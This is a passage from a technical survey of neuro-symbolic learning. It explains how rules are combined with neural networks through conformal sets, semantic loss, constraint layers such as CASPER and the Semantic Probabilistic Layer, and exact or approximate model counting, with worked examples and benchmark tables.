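The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. The independence assumption did harm only when the labels did not determine the concepts, because it hid the ambiguity. To decide whether to assume independence, an engineer needs to know whether the labels determine the concepts, which requires analyzing the rules and the data together.

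Developers sometimes want the network to be certain. Ahmed and colleagues add a training term that lowers the entropy (spread) of the distribution over the states the rules allow, so the network puts most of its probability on one of them. They justify this by assuming that examples of a class form distinct clusters, so a good classifier should be confident. If the data can't distinguish two allowed states, as with the swapped digits, the same term would reward confidence in either one.

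### Ways to represent linked doubt

The simplest remedy is to change the program's rules, for example by adding a coin toss and deriving "red" from heads and "green" from tails. The two colours then exclude each other, even though the toss is an independent event. Faronius and Dos Martires note that DeepProbLog can express any distribution this way because its underlying language is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this amounts to giving up independence among the original concepts, and that people who evaluate systems on shared benchmarks use the programs unchanged. The softmax in the driving system is the same type of remedy, and it works because its designers knew in advance which concepts excluded each other.

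When nobody knows in advance how the concepts depend on each other, the network has to learn the dependence. A mixture can represent it by averaging several models that each treat the concepts as independent. For the hidden traffic light, one component predicts red and not green, the other predicts green and not red, and each has a weight of 0.5. But a mixture may need many components. It needs ten to spread belief over all the digit pairs that add up to 9, and in general the number can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

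Autoregressive models are more flexible because each concept can depend on all the earlier ones. But they do not fit the compiled circuit, which needs one fixed probability per concept, so summing over states becomes hard again. The "pseudo-semantic loss" avoids this problem with an approximation. Probabilistic circuits, which generalise mixtures, keep the sum exact if their structure matches the compiled rules. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, consider probabilistic circuits difficult to scale to programs with many variables. They instead fill in the concepts over several steps, assuming independence only within each step.

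### Sets of values with a statistical guarantee

All these methods assume the network's probabilities are accurate. If the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to red lights that are present only 60 per cent of the time, an exact sum carries the error into the conclusion. Conformal prediction avoids this by replacing the probability with a set of possible values and guaranteeing how often the set contains the true value.

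The procedure needs *n* calibration images that have known concept values and were not in the network's training data. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true value. For an acceptable error rate *α*, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For a new image, the set contains every value whose score does not exceed the threshold. This set includes the true value with probability at least 1 − *α*.

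With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the set keeps every value with a probability of at least 0.25. If the network assigns a traffic light probabilities of 0.55 for red, 0.40 for green and 0.05 for off, the set is {red, green}. A poor network still meets the guarantee, but its sets are large.

A program can process such sets by running on every combination of values and collecting the outputs. If the pedestrian set is {no} and the light set is {red, green}, the traffic law returns {stop, go}, the same two actions that passed the consistency check when glare hid the light. Whenever the input sets contain the true concept values, the output set contains the correct action, so the guarantee also applies to the output set.

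With several concepts, the error rates add up. If two sets each miss the truth at most 10 per cent of the time, they could miss it in different images, so both are right in at least 80 per cent of cases. To be 90 per cent sure of ten concepts together, one could require 99 per cent for each. Unlike a product of probabilities, this bound holds however the concepts depend on one another, but the sets may become too large to be useful.

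Rules can shrink the sets again. If red and green exclude each other, the system can delete every combination that contains both. As long as the rule has no exceptions, this never removes the true combination, so the sets remain as reliable as before. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) introduces several ways to combine such sets with prior knowledge and compares them by set size and the computation required.

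The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but images from a new city don't, and neither do consecutive video frames, because they resemble their neighbours. The guarantee also holds only on average across images. If six in seven images are taken by day, sets that are right 95 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent by night still reach 90 per cent overall. Calibrating the concepts also requires concept labels, which developers of neuro-symbolic systems usually try to do without. If they have labels only for the final answer, they can calibrate only that answer.

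### Beliefs that change over time

A car receives a stream of images, and earlier ones carry information about the present. If the light was red a second ago, it is probably still red, even if glare now hides it. A system can use this by keeping a probability for each symbolic state and updating it with every image. It first predicts how the state may have changed,

*b*′(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *r*) *b*(*r*),

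where *b* is the old belief, *r* runs over the possible previous states, and *P*(*s* | *r*) is the probability of moving from *r* to *s*. It then multiplies each *b*′(*s*) by the likelihood of the new image in state *s*, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a light is either red or green and keeps its colour from one image to the next with probability 0.9. The system starts with a belief of 0.9 in red. If glare makes the next two images useless, the belief falls to 0.82 and then to 0.756. If the second image instead fits green three times as well as red, the weights are 0.756 for red and 0.244 × 3 = 0.732 for green, so the belief in red becomes 0.51. An extractor that used only this image and started with equal probabilities for both colours would give red 0.25.

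Rules can be built into the prediction step. If a light must turn yellow between green and red, the direct step from green to red gets probability zero, and no misleading image can raise it. But the calculation is large, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 states and about a million possible transitions between them. Tracking each concept separately would take much less computation, but it would lose the links between concepts at every step.

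The update also assumes that errors in successive images are independent, given the true state. But a reflection that makes a green light look red in one image will probably do so in the next. If three such images each favour red by two to one, the update multiplies these odds to eight to one, although all three images show the same reflection.

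## Can a model be built so that its outputs never break a rule?

Yes, a model can be built this way if the rules remain part of it when it makes predictions. A system that derives its answer by applying a rule to the concepts, as DeepProbLog does, cannot contradict that rule. Preventing violations is harder when the network itself predicts several linked values, such as all the labels on a road user or all the steps of a route. A developer can penalise violations during training, which makes them rarer, or add a final layer that cannot produce them.

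### Penalties during training

The semantic loss is one such penalty. For rules *α*, it is minus the logarithm of their weighted model count:

SL(*α*) = −log WMC(*α*).

Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that this loss depends only on what the rules mean. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) point out that penalties based on fuzzy logic can change when somebody rewrites a rule in an equivalent form.

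Training reduces the average loss on the training images but does not limit the loss on any other image. A network trained on daylight scenes may give a traffic light at dusk 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green. The loss for this image would be high, but the finished system does not calculate it, and rounding the two values gives a light that is both red and green.

Even a low loss on a particular image does not guarantee that the output for that image obeys the rules. Suppose there are ten concepts, the only rule is that they are never all true, and the network gives each a probability of 0.6. The forbidden state then has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, and the loss is about the same. But rounding each probability makes every concept true, which breaks the rule. With ten concepts, the rounded state always has a probability of at least 1/1,024, so only a loss below about 0.001 guarantees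 that it is allowed.

*Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the entropy term described earlier, which concentrates the probability on one consistent state. This should help with the rounding problem, because rounding then tends to find that state. But the term is still a penalty, and it doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

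The 2022 paper on Semantic Probabilistic Layers compares these penalties with such a layer on three tasks. In the first, a network finds the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its links removed. In the second, it receives a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicts how that person ranks four more. This prediction consists of 16 yes-or-no values, and only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations are valid rankings. In the third, it finds the least demanding route across a 12 × 12 map from the computer game Warcraft II. The table gives the percentage of predictions that obeyed the rules and, after the slash, the percentage that were correct in every value.

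| Method | Grid paths | Sushi rankings | Warcraft routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 7.0 / 5.6 | 2.7 / 1.0 | 56.9 / 55.0 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 / 28.5 | 69.8 / 15.0 | 61.2 / 59.4 |
| Semantic loss and entropy term | 91.6 / 30.1 | 96.0 / 18.2 | not tested |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 20.8 | 100 / 78.2 |

The penalties reduced violations far more here than in the driving videos of ROAD-R, where their effect was not significant. But even with the semantic loss, almost four in ten routes on the Warcraft maps were still invalid.

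### Multiplying by the rules

A Semantic Probabilistic Layer replaces the last layer of a network and computes

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) × *c*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*(*x*), with *Z*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) × *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is the input, *y* is one combination of output values, and the sum runs over all combinations. The calculation has four steps:

1. The network turns the image into numbers that set the parameters of *q*, a distribution over all combinations, including forbidden ones.
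2. A circuit compiled from the rules returns *c* = 1 for a combination that satisfies them and *c* = 0 for any other.
3. Multiplying *q* by *c* deletes the probability of every forbidden combination.
4. Dividing by *Z*, the probability that remains, makes the total 1 again.

A forbidden combination therefore has probability zero for every input, whatever the network has learned. The distribution *q* can capture dependencies between the values. It can be a mixture of independent models, which works with any rule circuit, or a richer circuit, as long as it splits up the variables in the same way as the rule circuit. Another version uses a single circuit, and the network sets weights inside the compiled rules.

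If *q* treats the values as independent, *Z* is the weighted model count inside the semantic loss, but the two methods use it differently in training. For correct values *y*\*, the layer's loss is −log *q*(*y*\* | *x*) + log *Z*(*x*), whereas a network with the penalty minimises −log *q*(*y*\* | *x*) − *w* log *Z*(*x*), where *w* is the weight of the penalty. The layer's loss depends only on how the probability is shared among the permitted combinations, so training does not push the network to move probability away from forbidden ones. A developer therefore cannot remove the layer after training and expect the rules to hold.

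To make a prediction, the layer searches for the most probable combination. For some circuits an exact search is too hard, so Ahmed and colleagues use an approximation that replaces sums with maxima. The approximation may miss the most probable combination, but it cannot return a forbidden one, because forbidden combinations have weight zero.

Two models that never break a rule can still differ in accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an older one on 12 datasets with hierarchical labels, each with between 56 and 4,130 classes linked by rules such as "every cat is an animal". Both layers' predictions always followed the hierarchy, but the new layer got every label right more often on 11 of the 12 datasets. On microalgae images, for example, it did so 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the older layer. On nine of the datasets, though, fewer than one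 in ten of the new layer's predictions were correct in every label.

### Adjusting one label at a time

The older layer is a forerunner of CCN+ (2024), which handles a wider range of rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes this family as clamping each score into an interval that is coherent with the other scores. If every cat is an animal, the score for "animal" must be at least as high as the score for "cat". When the network gives 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "animal", the layer raises "animal" to 0.8, so no threshold can label something a cat but not an animal. The layer does not need to sum the probabilities of whole states. However, CCN+ works with yes-or-no labels, so it needs a separate label for each value of a variable. A route across a 30 × 30 map has up to 900 possible cells at each step, and Konathala and colleagues report that CCN+ does not scale to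 this size.

CASPER, which Giunchiglia also worked on, keeps the idea of correcting one variable after another but handles variables with many values directly. It represents rules as clauses. A clause pairs some variables with sets of values, and it holds if at least one of these variables takes a value from its set. "The car stops if there is a pedestrian" becomes

{no}: pedestrian ∨ {stop}: action.

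The developer chooses an order for the variables, say pedestrian, light, action. Before the system is in use, a program works backwards through this order and looks for clauses that could leave a variable without any permitted value. Suppose the rules also include "at a green light, the car goes", which caused a conflict earlier:

{red, off}: light ∨ {go}: action.

No action belongs to both {stop} and {go}, so the two clauses can hold together only if at least one of their other parts is true. The program therefore adds the clause

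{no}: pedestrian ∨ {red, off}: light.

This step is called signed resolution. The new clause exposes the conflict when the layer sets the light, before it reaches the action. Konathala and colleagues prove that, after this compilation, any values that satisfy the rules for the earlier variables leave at least one permitted value for the next, so the layer never has to go back.

At prediction time, the layer goes through the variables in the chosen order. The values already fixed determine which values the next variable can take. If the network's highest-scoring value is permitted, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, the layer adjusts the scores so that the highest-scoring permitted value has the highest score overall. The adjustment is designed to change the distribution as little as possible, measured by Euclidean distance. For example, if a light scores 0.3 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.2 for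 off, and only red is permitted, the layer sets both red and green to 0.4 and adds a tiny margin in favour of red.

Finding the nearest distribution exactly requires sorting the scores, so CASPER uses a quicker formula. It averages the chosen value with every value that scored at least as high. If red has 0.2, green 0.5 and off 0.3, and only red is permitted, the formula gives all three values a third. The exact solution gives red and green 0.35 each and leaves off at 0.3. Red scores highest in both cases, again by a tiny margin, and Konathala and colleagues prove that the formula never changes which value the layer selects.

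The guarantee holds for every network, every input and every order of the variables, as long as the rules are satisfiable. But it covers only the highest-scoring value of each variable. In the first example, green still has a score of almost 0.4, so a later component that sampled from these scores would often pick the forbidden colour. The Semantic Probabilistic Layer gives a stronger guarantee, because it assigns probability zero to every forbidden combination.

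### A valid output can be an unlikely one

CASPER fixes each value without considering how well the remaining variables can fit it. Suppose that *Y*₁ is either A (0.55) or B (0.45), that *Y*₂ is either C (0.05) or D (0.95), and that A implies C. One can read A as "cyclist", B as "pedestrian", C as "there is a bicycle" and D as "there is no bicycle". If the two variables are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

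| Combination | Before the rule | After deleting and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.0275 | 0.058 |
| A, D | 0.5225 | 0 (forbidden) |
| B, C | 0.0225 | 0.047 |
| B, D | 0.4275 | 0.895 |

A network without rules would output (A, D), a cyclist without a bicycle. The Semantic Probabilistic Layer outputs (B, D), with a probability of about 0.90. CASPER's output depends on the order in which it sets the variables. If it starts with *Y*₁, it keeps A, since the rules permit A while C is still possible. It must then choose C, although the network gives "no bicycle" a probability of 0.95, and so it outputs (A, C), which had a probability of only 0.0275 before the rule was applied. If CASPER starts with *Y*₂, it keeps D, must then choose B, and outputs (B, D).

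Both outputs satisfy the rule, so a consistency check can't distinguish the good one from the bad. Starting with the variable that the network predicts more confidently helps in this example. But the developer sets CASPER's order in advance, and the more confident prediction may be the bicycle in one image and the person in the next.

Changing the order of corrections doesn't help if the rules are wrong. In the earlier example, two traffic rules conflict when a pedestrian is at a green light. Suppose the network correctly detects both, with probabilities of 0.9 for the pedestrian, 0.95 for green, 0.04 for red and 0.01 for off. If CASPER starts with the pedestrian, it changes the light to red and the car stops. If it starts with the light, it keeps green, removes the pedestrian and the car goes. Renormalising doesn't solve the problem either. If the network gives stopping and going equal probability,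 "no pedestrian, green" has a weight of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, compared with 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for "pedestrian, red". Konathala and colleagues warn that their layer would enforce mistaken rules just as reliably as correct ones. An engineer therefore needs to find such conflicts before adding a layer, because they won't be visible in its outputs.

### Valid and optimal paths

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on Warcraft maps of 12 × 12 and 30 × 30 cells. Each kind of terrain has a weight, from 0.8 for grass to 9.2 for water, and the network receives only the image of the map. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the opposite corner. It is optimal if no valid path has a lower total weight. The rules describe a walk, which may revisit cells, and a later step removes any loops.

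The comparison includes three systems that approximate the reasoning: DeepSoftLog, CTSketch and Scallop, which keeps only the most probable derivations. The table gives the percentage of paths that are valid and, after the slash, the percentage that are optimal. "Timed out" means a method needed more than five seconds per training example.

| Method | 12 × 12 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 62.5 / 59.7 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
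| Scallop | 66.1 / 63.6 | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3 / 65.1 | 5.8 / 4.8 |
| CTSketch | 62.8 / 60.4 | 6.1 / 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 / 74.2 | timed out |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER, training only | 60.5 / 57.8 | 9.4 / 5.7 |
| CASPER, prediction only | 100 / 78.3 | 100 / 11.5 |
| CASPER, both | 100 / 78.7 | 100 / 12.1 |

On the large maps, CASPER always produced a valid path, while the approximate systems that finished did so less than 7 per cent of the time. Here, these systems used the rules only in training, so the rules worked like penalties. The network without rules classified 97.5 per cent of the links between neighbouring cells correctly. A 30 × 30 grid has 1,740 links, so the network made more than 40 errors per map, and a single error can break a path.

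However, only 12.1 per cent of CASPER's paths on the large maps were optimal, and about 40 per cent were at most a tenth worse than the best path. The layer also removed a useful warning sign. When the network without rules produced a valid path on a large map, that path was optimal about four times in five, so validity was good evidence of quality. CASPER's paths are all valid, so validity no longer helps to tell good paths from bad ones. Konathala and colleagues themselves note that errors may go unnoticed when all outputs look valid.

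The order in which CASPER fixes the steps is probably not the main reason for the low share of optimal routes. In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict the cell for each step, and about 7 per cent of the resulting routes were optimal. An exact search over the same kind of scores, limited to moves down and right, did no better, at 6.3 per cent. They conclude that the network finds roughly the right corridor but cannot rank neighbouring routes within it, a problem that a better layer would not fix.

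The gain comes from enforcing the rules at prediction time. A network trained with CASPER but run without it did about as well as one that had never used the rules. Adding the layer to a network already trained without it gave nearly the whole improvement, so developers can add it to an existing model without retraining. During training, Konathala and colleagues also penalise the distance between the raw and corrected scores, because the averaging would otherwise remove the training signal about which of the averaged values was right. On the large maps, the penalty raised the share of optimal paths from 11.0 to 12.1 per cent, which is within the variation between training runs.

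All these figures come from CASPER's developers, who also ran the competing methods. They list the Semantic Probabilistic Layer as timed out even on the small maps, but this doesn't prove that it is unusable there, since Ahmed and colleagues trained it on maps of that size in 2022. In that earlier test, 78.2 per cent of its paths matched the reference path exactly. CASPER scored 73.9 per cent on the same measure, but the two papers encode paths differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that the older layer is more accurate.

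The comparison also leaves out systems in which the network predicts only the cost of each cell and a standard shortest-path program finds the route. Konathala and colleagues exclude them because the program chooses the path, not the network. These systems also return a valid path every time, so a developer can use one instead of a constraint layer whenever a suitable program exists.

### Sudoku and sums of digits

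The Sudoku experiment used 10,000 boards with handwritten hints. One network reads the hints, a second fills in the board, and a third blanks out doubtful cells, which a logic program then completes. CASPER corrects the second network's output. After this correction, 66.0 per cent of the boards were entirely right, compared with 25.2 per cent for CTSketch and 18.9 per cent for A-NeSI, another approximate system. By the end of the pipeline, CASPER's lead over CTSketch was much smaller (84.7 per cent against 81.0) because the logic program repairs many of the remaining errors. With a language model in place of the second network, the final figures were 81.8 per cent for CASPER and 80.0 per cent for CTSketch.

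CASPER doesn't guarantee a valid Sudoku board, because compiling the rules for all 81 cells together is infeasible. The layer instead enforces "no digit twice" separately on each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Every cell belongs to three of these groups, so a correction that removes a duplicate from a row can create one in a column.

In a third set of experiments, a network reads handwritten digits and predicts their sum, and the rule is that the predicted sum must equal the total of the digits it read. With 16 digits, a network without the CASPER layer read 98.8 per cent of the digits correctly but got 4.3 per cent of the sums right. Adding the layer after training raised the share of correct sums to 84.0 per cent and left the accuracy on the digits almost unchanged. The layer did the addition, which ordinary code could also do. Several competing systems simply added up the digits, so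 their outputs also obeyed the rule.

Konathala and colleagues trained all the networks in these arithmetic experiments with full supervision, labeling every digit as well as the sum. The results therefore do not test grounding, because each network learned what a 4 looks like from the labels. They also do not show whether a network trained only on sums, with the same layer on top, would attach the right meaning to its digits.

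## How much harder are these systems to train and run?

An ordinary network makes a prediction in one pass through its layers. A probabilistic neuro-symbolic system also has to compute a weighted model count, a sum whose number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. In the usual test case, a network learns to read handwritten digits when the only labels are the sums of the numbers they form. Six pairs of digits add up to 13. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 135, which is the sum of 64 pairs of two-digit numbers. Each further digit multiplies the number of pairs by about ten, so the count for two 15-digit numbers can need around 10¹⁵ terms.

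### Why counting is hard

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, where each proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a count above zero proves that a solution exists.

Counting the states that satisfy a rule can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose the rule is a long list of alternatives, such as "fog and a red light, or a pedestrian and a cyclist, or …". Each alternative immediately gives a satisfying state. But the alternatives overlap, and nobody knows a fast way to count exactly how many states satisfy at least one of them.

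Weighted counting is no easier than unweighted counting. If a network gives each of *n* concepts a probability of 0.5, every state has weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the weighted count by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying states. Under the traffic law, for example, "stop" has probability 0.75, so it holds in 0.75 × 4 = 3 states.

### What compilation saves

Compilation does the hard computation once, before training. This saves time because training needs a count for every example in every pass through the data. Compilation is still #P-hard in the worst case, because if it were always fast, counting would be fast too. But Ahmed and colleagues point out that real constraints often contain repeated sub-problems, which a compiler can solve once and reuse.

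CASPER compiles rules into clauses and never computes a count, but it faces a similar worst case. Konathala and colleagues prove that its compilation takes time of order

(*r* + *n*) × *k*^(*w*+1),

for *r* clauses, *n* variables, at most *k* values per variable and a conflict width of *w*. To find the conflict width, one draws a link between any two variables that share a clause. One then goes through the variables from last to first and links all the earlier neighbours of each variable to one another, because a compiled clause may mention them together. The width is the largest number of earlier neighbours that any variable ends up with.

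Doubling the number of clauses and variables only doubles this bound, but the width affects it far more. With *k* = 10, increasing the width from 2 to 6 raises the last factor from 10³ to 10⁷, making the bound ten thousand times larger.

The order of the variables alone can make this difference. Suppose the type of road appears in six rules, each linking it to a different variable. The width is 1 if the road type comes first in the order, because every other variable then has one earlier neighbour, and 6 if it comes last, because it then has six. In a Sudoku row, all nine cells exclude one another, so the width is 8 in any order, and the last factor is 9⁹, or about 390 million. That is only an upper bound, and CASPER does handle single rows, but it fits with the failure to compile the whole board.

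### Gradients are hard too

Training needs gradients, so one might hope to skip the count itself. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, show why this doesn't help. The derivative of a weighted count with respect to the probability of a concept *x* is

WMC(*φ* | *x*) − WMC(*φ* | ¬*x*),

the count with *x* fixed as true minus the count with *x* fixed as false. If a pedestrian has probability 0.2, "stop" has probability 1 with a red light and 0.2 without one, so the derivative for "red light" is 0.8. Conversely, every count is also a derivative. If one adds a new concept *t* and requires "*φ* and *t*", the derivative with respect to *t* is the count of *φ*. Exact gradients are therefore as hard as exact counts.

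Training usually works with approximate gradients. Maene and colleagues prove that computing even these is NP-hard in general, if the relative error must stay within *ε* except with probability at most *δ*. They use relative error because the true gradient may be tiny. If it is one millionth, an estimate of zero has a very small absolute error, but the network learns nothing from it.

The obvious method is to draw random states from the network's probabilities and check which satisfy the formula. The number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/WMC. If only one state of 30 yes-or-no concepts satisfies the formula, and an untrained network gives each concept a probability of 0.5, about one draw in a billion succeeds.

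Sampling gets easier as the network becomes confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, sampled gradients began to match the exact ones after about 700 training steps, all taken with exact gradients. They also prove that, in the worst case, sampling works only once the network misclassifies no more than a roughly constant number of concepts, however many there are in total. Labelling some of the concepts directly therefore doesn't remove the need for better approximations.

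Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only states that satisfy the rules. The number of samples it needs does not grow with the size of the formula, but finding such states requires a satisfiability solver, which can take exponential time. They compared the direction of its gradients with that of the exact gradients on 274 formulas from model-counting competitions. A score of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation. WeightME averaged between 0.72 and 0.82 on the three competition years, and ordinary sampling scored between 0.00 and 0.04. On the driving requirements of ROAD-R, WeightME scored 0.96, and a fuzzy method that needs little computation scored 0.92.

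In a second test, the researchers checked whether each fast method could train the probabilities until the formula held, using 33 easier formulas. None did so consistently, although exact solvers handle all 33 easily. The ROAD-R result suggests that competition formulas may be harder than typical neuro-symbolic rules. Still, avoiding exact counting because of its worst case may give worse results on a particular problem than using it.

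### Adding up only part of the sum

Scallop is a programming language with 18 built-in ways of tracking how a program reaches its conclusions, eight of which support training (*Scallop*, 2023). It keeps the *k* most probable derivations of an answer and drops the rest. Suppose two digits must add up to 9 and an untrained network gives each of the ten possible pairs a probability of 0.01. The exact probability of the sum is 0.10, but with *k* = 3 Scallop calculates 0.03. The seven dropped pairs also receive no gradient, so if the true pair is one of them, this training step reinforces only wrong pairs.

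The developer chooses how many derivations to keep, but the resulting error depends on how much probability the dropped ones hold. In the experiments in *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), Scallop's shortcut took 5.5 minutes and reached 77.1 per cent accuracy at identifying leaves from three features, while its exact mode took 55.6 minutes and reached 76.9 per cent. On sums of three-digit numbers, however, the shortcut averaged 75.2 per cent and varied widely between runs, compared with 87.4 per cent for exact reasoning.

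Valentin and colleagues propose a search that bounds the error in its result. It fixes one concept at a time and stops exploring a branch as soon as the answer is certain. In the image with 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", a red light means the car must stop whether or not there is a pedestrian, so the probability of "stop" is between 0.9 and 1. The search then needs to look for a pedestrian only in the branch without a red light, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 and gives exactly 0.92. A developer can interrupt the search at any time, and the true probability always lies between the two bounds.

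In its exact mode, this method learned to add four-digit numbers with 83.2 per cent accuracy, using 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example. DeepProbLog timed out on three-digit numbers. Stopping early cut the reasoning time to 0.27 seconds and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Only the version that stops at a time limit finished with eight-digit numbers.

But correct bounds do not ensure that the network learns. When the task was to tell valid 4 × 4 Sudoku boards from invalid ones, a limit of 0.06 seconds per example gave 53 per cent accuracy, which is close to chance. Raising the limit to 0.08 seconds gave 88 per cent. At the shorter limit, the bounds were presumably still so far apart that their midpoint carried almost no information.

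### Replacing the sum with something cheaper

A-NeSI trains a second network to estimate the count, using data that a program generates without human labels. The program draws random concept probabilities, draws a state from them and applies the rules to get the output. The second network learns to predict this output from the probabilities. It predicts each digit of a sum separately, so for 15-digit numbers it needs 152 outputs instead of one for each of about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums. The label error then passes back through this network to the concept extractor.

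The method does not bound the error, and errors in the second network bias the extractor's training. The second network also needs training on probabilities like those the extractor will produce, so someone has to choose a distribution to draw them from. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls this requirement a significant limitation. An optional component can restore consistency by assigning zero probability to impossible values as the network builds its answer one value at a time.

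*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) stores the program as a table and compresses it. To add 1,024 digits, it splits the sum into layers of two-number additions. The last layer's table has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns, or more than 21 million entries. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is *i* + *j*, which equals *i* × 1 + 1 × *j*, so two short lists for the rows and two for the columns can reproduce the whole table. This kind of compression has a bound on its error, which is almost zero for addition.

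However, the bound doesn't cover everything the method does. In the version for large sums, each layer calculates only the expected value of its result and replaces the distribution with a curve that peaks there. If one digit is certainly 0 and the other is equally likely to be 1 or 7, the sum is 1 or 7, but the curve peaks at 4. A person must also split the program into parts, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible for complex tasks.

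A system's accuracy on sums can be a poor guide to how well it reads the digits. In the test with 1,024 digits per sum, CTSketch got 2.7 per cent of the sums right and A-NeSI 1.2 per cent, but CTSketch read 93.7 per cent of the digits correctly and A-NeSI only 17.9 per cent. Even CTSketch misread about 65 digits per sum on average, so the errors must have cancelled out in nearly all the sums it got right.

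Fuzzy logic avoids the count, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. But equivalent rules can train a network differently. In the earlier driving system, splitting the safety rule into one rule for the light and one for the car lowered the product from 0.724 to 0.62. It also raised the derivative with respect to "brake" from 0.92 to 1.11, which pushes the network harder towards braking.

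Fuzzy training can also get stuck. The Łukasiewicz version calculates "*a* and *b*" as *a* + *b* − 1, or as 0 if that is negative. Two statements with the value 0.4 therefore give 0. Slightly different values also give 0, so there is no gradient to train on. The Gödel version takes the smaller of two values for "and" and the larger for "or", so only one concept at a time receives a gradient. Its gradients scored about 0.1 on the competition formulas in tests by Maene and colleagues.

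### Prediction can be cheaper than training

Once trained, CTSketch and one version of A-NeSI can take the most probable value of each concept and run the ordinary program once, without adding up states. This takes as little computation as checking a complete state. The answer obeys the rules, but it isn't always the most probable answer. Suppose "red light" and "pedestrian" each have probability 0.4 in an image and are independent. The most probable state has neither, with probability 0.36, so the program returns "go" even though the probability that the car should stop is 0.64.

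### Circuits on graphics processors

Graphics processors apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers, but a circuit connects its additions and multiplications irregularly. Systems have therefore often evaluated circuits one operation at a time on an ordinary processor. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges the circuit into layers. Where a connection skips a layer, it inserts a step that passes the value on unchanged, so that each layer depends only on the one before it. A graphics processor can then compute all the values in a layer at once with standard operations. *KLay* also merges identical parts of different circuits, and it reports speed-ups of several orders of magnitude.

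*Lobster* (2025) introduces a similar approach for whole programs in Datalog, a logic programming language, and reports that it consistently outperforms earlier systems. Such work makes each evaluation faster but doesn't change how quickly the number of operations grows. If a method goes through every pair of numbers with the right sum, a thousandfold speed-up lets it handle numbers three digits longer in the same time.

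### Training times on sums of digits

In their experiments with sums of digits, Konathala and colleagues also timed one epoch (a single pass through the training data). The table gives seconds per epoch, again with a limit of five seconds per training example.

| Method | 2 digits | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits | 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 58.4 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
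| CCN+ | 26.9 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 4.1 | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Scallop (ordinary processor) | 3,100 | 3,400 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 33.3 | 386.6 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI | 11.8 | 24.7 | 66.4 | 232.3 | 995.8 |
| CTSketch | 0.62 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 239.2 |
| CASPER | 1.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 62.3 | 240.3 |

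CASPER took almost exactly as long as CTSketch on 1,024 digits, and its outputs always obeyed the rule. But CASPER does less than DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each sum and can therefore learn digits from sums alone.

The time limit also affects which methods count as failures. The exact search of Valentin and colleagues trained successfully, but at 6.1 seconds per example on four-digit numbers, it would have exceeded the limit.

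One can compute the exact probability of a sum of 16 digits by adding the digits one at a time and keeping only the probability of each running total. This takes about 11,000 multiplications and avoids enumerating 10¹⁶ terms. The general systems timed out on this problem, although it is easy once one spots this structure.

DeepSoftLog uses such a shortcut to add two long numbers. Its developers wrote a rule that works from right to left, as people do on paper, and passes on only the carry, which is 0 or 1. Each position then has 100 possible pairs of digits and two possible carries, so adding two 100-digit numbers involves about 20,000 combinations instead of 10²⁰⁰. In tests by Konathala and colleagues, DeepSoftLog got 28.0 per cent of these sums right, CASPER 13.8 per cent and CTSketch 8.5 per cent. One misread digit among 200 usually makes the sum wrong, so small differences in digit accuracy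 produce large differences in these scores. If every digit has to be right, the scores correspond to digit accuracies of about 99.4, 99.0 and 98.8 per cent.

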